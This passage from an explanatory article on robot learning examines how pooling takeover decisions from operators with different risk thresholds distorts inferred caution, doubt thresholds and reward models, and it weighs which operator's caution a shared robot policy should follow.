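| They think crashes are five times as likely | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| They find takeovers easy ($c = 2$) | 2% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| They are rushed | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| They fear blame | 2% | 4% | 2% | 10% |

A supervisor who counts the damage itself as a loss of 500 would match the first row in every column, so the engineer also needs a test in which damage is certain. Real people may have several of these reasons at once. If so, the threshold will move only part of the way.

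It also helps to ask supervisors how likely they think it is that the robot will crash, that it will recover by itself and that a takeover will work. The engineer could ask before only some of the decisions, because asking every time might make people more careful than usual. People are poor at putting numbers on very small risks, so the engineer could check their answers with small bets on simulated runs, like the one that Nadia accepted and Ines refused.

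The learner can then use each person's own estimate in place of the true probability. Both women start to take over when the true risk is 5%, which Nadia would estimate at 10% and Ines at 5%. If a takeover is certain to work and the costs are known, $\alpha$ is the estimate multiplied by $L/c$. This gives $0.10 \times 100/10 = 1$ for Nadia, which means she is risk-neutral, and still gives 0.5 for Ines.

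## What happens when operators with different thresholds are pooled?

Robots rarely learn from a single supervisor, because warehouses work in shifts and large fleets need many operators. Engineers therefore often pool the operators' data, fitting one model or training one policy as if all the data came from one person.

Operators can differ a lot in how much they intervene. In *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that learn from corrections, three operators taught a robot arm to hang up a mug. In the first round, human control accounted for about 35% of one operator's data and about 16% of each of the others'.

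### Two operators in one log

Suppose operator A takes over whenever the risk of a crash is above 2%, and operator B whenever it is above 10%. They work equal hours with the same robots. Each run has one dangerous moment, when the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The log doesn't record who was on duty.

In the pooled log, nobody takes over when the crash risk is below 2%, half of the runs between 2% and 10% end in a takeover, and all runs above 10% do. An engineer who fits the takeover formula for one risk-neutral supervisor, with the crash cost set to 100, will get a takeover cost of about 6 and choice noise of about 4. The fitted model predicts a takeover 16% of the time at a 2% risk, half the time at 6% and 84% of the time at 10%. The engineer will conclude that the supervisor often makes mistakes, although neither A nor B makes any.

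Suppose operators A and B both assign a loss of 10 to a takeover and 100 to a crash, but A judges risks by CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ and B is risk-neutral. A robot that hands over control when the crash risk reaches 6% suits neither of them. At a 4% risk it carries on, which A scores as a loss of 20, twice that of a takeover. At 8% it hands over, which gives B a loss of 10 to avoid an average loss of 8.

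With enough data, the engineer might notice that the takeover rate rises in steps rather than along a smooth curve. But one supervisor who tossed a coin before each run to choose between the two thresholds would produce the same steps. If the log has no way to link decisions by the same person, the engineer can't use it to distinguish a spread of thresholds from noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a more general version of this problem. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's data. They represent a person's identity and random errors with the same missing variable. For systems such as chatbots that learn from people's comparisons of two options, they prove that the standard method ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that people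 prefer an option to the alternatives.

With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority, however strongly the minority feels. Suppose two operators like B and one like A face a 5% risk. Each B prefers letting the robot run by 5 units, while A prefers a takeover by 15. The Borda count favours letting it run, but a takeover has the higher average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The standard method does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Differences in risk attitude don't meet that condition, because they change people's scores for letting the robot run but not for a takeover, whose result is certain.

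Pooling also gives cautious people more influence. A takes over in 90% of runs and B in 50%, so A supplies $90/140$, or 64%, of the takeovers. Every correction at a risk between 2% and 10% comes from A. A robot that trains only on corrections will therefore learn A's way of driving at those risks, and a blend of both people's driving at higher risks.

### When anyone can stop the robot

If A and B watch the same robot and either can stop it, A always acts first, so the log reflects only A's threshold of 2%.

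With more watchers, the group becomes more cautious even if no individual does. Suppose each of $n$ watchers has a threshold drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 20%. The group's threshold is the lowest of these. It exceeds $t$ only if all $n$ thresholds do, which has probability $(1 - t/20\%)^n$. Adding this up over all values of $t$ gives the expected threshold:

$$\int_0^{20\%}\left(1 - \frac{t}{20\%}\right)^n dt = \frac{20\%}{n+1}.$$

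One watcher has an expected threshold of 10%, a group of three has 5% and a group of nine has 2%. If an engineer moved a robot from a site with one watcher to a site with nine, and treated each group as one person with fixed costs, they would infer an $\alpha$ about five times smaller at the second site.

Random slips add up in the same way. If each of three watchers has a 5% chance of stopping a safe robot, the chance that at least one of them stops it is about 14%. Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but watchers who expect someone else to act might step in later than they would alone.

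### How existing systems pool supervisors

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early study of how to divide a few people's attention among many robots, assumed that every person would do the same thing in the same situation. Its software chooses which robots get help, so the supervisors' own takeover thresholds play no part, and the assumption affects only what people do once they have the controls.

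*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that all supervisors act alike. In one experiment, two people helped four robot arms push blocks around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A robot that learns the average of two such corrections may push the block straight at the obstacle. IIFL instead learns a score for every possible action, so both routes can score well. It averaged 36 successes per trial, compared with 7 for a version that learns a single action for each situation.

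Datta and colleagues point out that one person's inconsistency and differences between people look the same in the data, and their model handles both. This is good enough for avoiding an obstacle, where either route is acceptable, but less helpful for deciding whether to take over at a 4% risk. A model that accurately represents both choices will predict that people take over half the time, which is the same as the pooled rate, and the robot still has to choose between them.

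*Learning from Fleet Experience*, a 96-robot study from October 2026, pooled its operators' takeovers to train a starting policy and doesn't describe any record of who made each one. In each training batch, the software also ignored the corrections that the policy fitted worst. According to the paper, a poor fit doesn't prove that a correction was wrong. The software could ignore more corrections from an operator with an unusual style than from their colleagues.

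The same study provides some evidence for pooling. After training on corrections from a single robot, the policy's success rate at assembling a stool fell from 63% to under 2%. With corrections from four robots, it reached 80%. The study suggests that the single-robot policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Four robots also supplied more data, so the result doesn't show how much the variety of operators helped. With 16 robots, the rate fell back to 63%, possibly because people couldn't watch so many robots properly.

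The operators also differed in skill. When six of them controlled the robot directly to pack a phone, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Pooling can therefore mix differences in skill with differences in threshold. The final stage of training used no takeovers, so the operators' thresholds could affect the result only through the starting policy.

### What pooling does to a doubt threshold

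The fleet study adapted a method from *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). *HG-DAgger* trained a car to weave between parked vehicles, with a human expert taking over whenever the car seemed to be in an unsafe state. The car's policy consists of several neural networks, and the method measures the policy's *doubt* by how much their outputs differ. It records the doubt at every takeover and sets a safety threshold equal to the average of the last quarter of the recorded values. It uses only the later takeovers because the policy is closer to its final form by then.

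In simulation, the car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states with doubt above the threshold as when it started in states below it. The threshold's exact value mattered, because raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous places as safe, and lowering it marked safe places as dangerous.

Kelly and colleagues describe learning from one expert. If operator $i$ contributes $n_i$ of the takeovers in the last quarter of the log, with average doubt $d_i$, the pooled threshold is

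$$\tau = \frac{\sum_i n_i d_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Each person's influence thus depends on how often they take over and when they worked. For A and B, suppose doubt matches the risk of a crash exactly, and that the risk in each run rises gradually to a peak that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. A always steps in at 2% and B at 10%. If they alternate shifts and each supervises 100 runs, A takes over 90 times and B 50 times, so the pooled threshold is $(90 \times 2 + 50 \times 10)/140 \approx 4.9\%$. Weighting the two people equally would give 6%.

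If A works the first 100 runs and B the next 100, the last quarter of the log contains only B's takeovers, so the estimated threshold is 10%. If they work in the opposite order, the estimate is 2%, a difference due only to the shift rota.

The pooled threshold also falls as the robot improves. If the peak risk never exceeds 12%, A takes over in 10 of 12 runs and B in 2 of 12, which brings the pooled threshold down to 3.3%. Once the peak stays below 10%, B never takes over, so the pooled threshold equals A's.

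If danger appears suddenly, the error goes the other way. A then takes over at an average risk of 11% and B at 15%, because both often face risks far above their thresholds. The pooled average is 12.4%, which is higher than either person's threshold.

Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy. They proposed that a later system could use doubt to decide when to switch to a safer controller, in which case these errors would affect how the car drives.

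### What operator labels can recover

An engineer can discover that operators differ by looking at pairs of decisions known to come from the same person, even if that person isn't named. If A and B each face a 4% risk twice, A takes over both times and B neither time. A single supervisor who took over at random half the time would take over exactly once in half of such pairs. The two decisions should come from different days, because a tired supervisor may behave consistently for one afternoon.

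Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, similarly conclude that when language models are trained on people's preferences, the average reward across different types of people can't be learned from anonymous data. If each judgement is paired with a second one from the same person, a corrected training method can get closer to the policy that is best on average, but it still only approximates that policy.

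Full labels reveal each operator's threshold, which in the CVaR model is $\alpha c/L$. If A and B share the same costs and beliefs, then

$$\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B} = \frac{2\%}{10\%} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The costs cancel in the ratio, so the engineer can learn the ratio without knowing the costs, but can't learn the two values that way. With $c = 10$ and $L = 100$, the values are 0.2 and 1. With the same $c$ and $L = 50$, they are 0.1 and 0.5, and the ratio is still 1 to 5.

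But B's $\alpha$ can't be more than 1, so the ratio limits A's to at most 0.2. Under these assumptions, A must be risk-averse, however bad a crash would be. This would still be true if both exaggerated the danger equally, because that would lower both thresholds by the same factor. Both could be risk-neutral, though, if A alone exaggerates the danger fivefold or dreads a crash five times as much as B does.

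Labels from several people can also help to recover the task's rewards, but only if the people face different conditions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who share one reward function. One expert's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state, as Magnac and Thesmar's result implies. A second expert adds another set of unknowns, but both sets must lead to the same reward, which gives one equation for every pair of state and action. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns, and the experts' behaviour determines the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if $2|S| - 1$ of the equations are independent. A supervisor who can only take over or let the robot run has two actions, which gives $2|S|$ equations, so all but one of them must be independent.

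Two experts can satisfy the condition if their environments differ, or if one is more patient than the other. A and B watch the same robots in the same place. If they were equally patient and shared a reward, this model would predict identical behaviour, so it couldn't explain their different thresholds. An engineer would have to add risk attitude as another unknown. Lazzati and Metelli found that variety in the environment also helps to identify a person's utility function, so the engineer would learn more by moving A and B between sites than by adding a third operator at the same one.

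Some rewards remain hidden however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of people's actions and everything else in the model, such as rain. Giving the robot an extra reward of 20 whenever it is dry outside would not change anyone's behaviour, so nobody could detect that reward or rule it out from the logs. This is usually harmless, because the robot can't affect the weather to pursue the reward. A similar reward for a dry floor would be harmful if it were given to a robot that could mop, because that robot could pursue it.

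### Modelling a group of operators

If each decision is labelled with the operator who made it, the simplest approach is to fit a separate model for each person, as Singh and colleagues did for their ten drivers. This avoids combining different people's decisions, but it needs enough risky decisions from each person, so it doesn't work for a new operator who hasn't made any.

A *hierarchical model* shares information between people by assuming that their thresholds come from a common distribution. Suppose past operators' thresholds average 6%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a new operator's first few decisions suggest a threshold of 2%, with a standard error of 4 points. The model weights the two figures equally and estimates 4%. If further decisions still suggest 2% but reduce the standard error to 1 point, the estimate falls to 2.2%. This is sensible on average, but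 the model at first underestimates how cautious an unusually cautious person is.

A *mixture model* assumes a few types of operator and infers which type each person is. Suppose the types are like A and B, except that each makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If a new operator lets the robot run at a 4% risk, the odds that they are like B rise from even to 19:1. The learner can infer a lot from one decision, but only if operators really fall into these types. Someone with a threshold of 5% will look like B when the risk is 4% and like A when it is 6%.

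Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration*, compared several ways to predict the moves of players in the video game StarCraft II. Sorting the players into three groups and training a separate network on each group's share of the data gave an average error 62% higher than training one network on everyone. A shared network with a short personal code for each player did about as well as the pooled network. Adding memory of earlier moves reduced the error to 99% of the pooled network's, and adding both memory and the personal code reduced it to 87%. Predicting moves in a game is very different from predicting takeovers, but the results suggest that models should share data between people while allowing for individual differences.

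For supervisors, it would make sense to use the same crash and takeover costs for everyone and let $\alpha$ differ between people. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) similarly learns one task reward from people who use different strategies. This helps only if the supervisors really do have the same costs; otherwise, the model will count differences in task preferences as differences in risk attitude.

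When an engineer has no labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can still measure the disagreement by learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a chatbot dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the learner which was which. Observed features explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 77% and 89% when the learner had only one kind of judgement. From the lower figure, the engineer can tell that something is missing from the data, but not whether it is a difference between people or one person's inconsistency.

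### Harder robots for careful people

A manager may sensibly assign the most careful operators to the least reliable robots, but this makes their logs misleading. Suppose two operators have the same 10% threshold. One supervises robots with risks spread evenly from 0 to 20% and takes over in half of the runs. The other supervises robots with risks spread evenly from 0 to 40% and takes over in three quarters of them. A learner that compares only how often they take over will wrongly infer that the second operator is more cautious.

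Recording the risk solves this only if the estimates are right for both kinds of robot. If A's robots have worn brakes that double the true risk, and the logged estimates don't account for this, A's 2% threshold will look like 1%. The inferred ratio of $\alpha$ between A and B will then be 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5.

Pooling creates a different mistake. If operator A supervises only old robots and operator B only new ones, a single-person model can fit the log perfectly by making a crash of an old robot five times as bad as a crash of a new one. More data from the same arrangement would never correct this.

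The best remedy is to assign robots to operators at random, or at least to have people swap for some shifts. Engineers could also show everyone the same recorded runs, as Jiang and colleagues did when they found that novices step in earlier. Even if the robots are comparable at first, they may diverge if each person's corrections shape the robot they supervise. In *I3L*, one operator had control for about 35% of the first round but about 20% of all three rounds combined, while the other two fell from about 16% to 12% and 15%. Each operator's robot had a separate training history, so the later figures reflect differences between the robots as well as between the people.

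### Whose caution should the robot adopt?

If a robot can recognise who is on duty, it can hand over at that person's threshold. A shared policy needs a single level of caution, and A and B differ enough to leave the designer a wide choice. The table assumes the shared costs from the start of the section, with $\alpha = 0.2$ for A and 1 for B.

| What the robot follows | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The average of their thresholds | 6% |
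| The average weighted by takeovers, if danger rises gradually | 4.9% |
| The average of their scores | 3.3% |
| The median threshold | Anything from 2% to 10% |
| The most cautious operator | 2% |
| B's threshold, treating A's extra caution as an error | 10% |

An average has the advantage of counting everybody. Averaging scores also takes into account how strongly people feel, which is why A's dislike of risk pulls the threshold down to 3.3%. Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging rewards because other ways of combining them can depend on numbers that choices don't reveal. One alternative is to pick the option that is best for whoever is worst off. At a 4% risk, letting the robot run scores −20 for A and −4 for B, while a takeover scores −10 for both, so a takeover is better under this rule. Adding 15 to both of A's scores changes none of A's choices, but letting the robot run is now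 better under the same rule. A takeover has the higher average in both cases.

Averaging scores has a similar problem, because the result depends on each person's units. Doubling all of A's scores wouldn't change A's threshold either, but it would lower the average-score threshold from 3.3% to 2.7%. A designer therefore needs some reason to think that 10 units mean the same to both people.

The median avoids comparing how strongly people feel, and it resists extreme values and manipulation. Suppose five operators have thresholds of 2%, 4%, 8%, 10% and 10%. The average is 6.8% and the median is 8%. If one of the last two wants a bolder robot and deliberately waits until 20% to take over, the average rises to 8.8% but the median stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences when a learner combines them by Borda count. A supervisor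 who misreported by delaying takeovers would let robots run into real danger. However, the median can ignore a minority with much more to lose, and with only two operators it doesn't determine which threshold between theirs to use.

Following the most cautious operator guarantees that the robot never takes a risk one of its supervisors would have refused, which is attractive when a crash could injure someone. But the rule tends to become stricter as operators join. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the expected lowest threshold among 19 operators is 1%. One operator's misunderstanding could then determine how the whole fleet behaves.

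The remaining option is to correct caution that the designer believes is mistaken. If A thinks crashes are five times as likely as they really are, a robot with better information has no reason to copy the 2% threshold. Some designers already limit how far their robots follow people. Teegavarapu and colleagues use human corrections, which are often no improvement, only as soft guidance. Wan and colleagues' system, Sirius-Fleet, has robots ask for help when they predict failure and relaxes its thresholds as the robots improve.

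A dislike of risk is harder to call a mistake, and whether it is one may depend on who suffers the loss. If a company faces 10,000 separate runs, each with a 2% risk of a crash, letting them all continue would lead to about 200 crashes and a total loss of about 20,000, compared with 100,000 for taking over every time. If crashes only damage boxes, the company can reasonably overrule A. If they injure workers, savings on the other runs don't compensate the people who are hurt, and the workers' own attitude to risk may matter more than A's or the company's.

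A designer who doesn't yet know why A is cautious has good reason to keep A's threshold until a test shows why, because wrongly raising it can waste more than wrongly keeping it. If a crash really costs 100, a robot that keeps A's threshold wastes at most 8 per takeover, by paying 10 to avoid an average loss of 2. If a crash really costs 500, raising the threshold to 10% can waste almost 40 per run.
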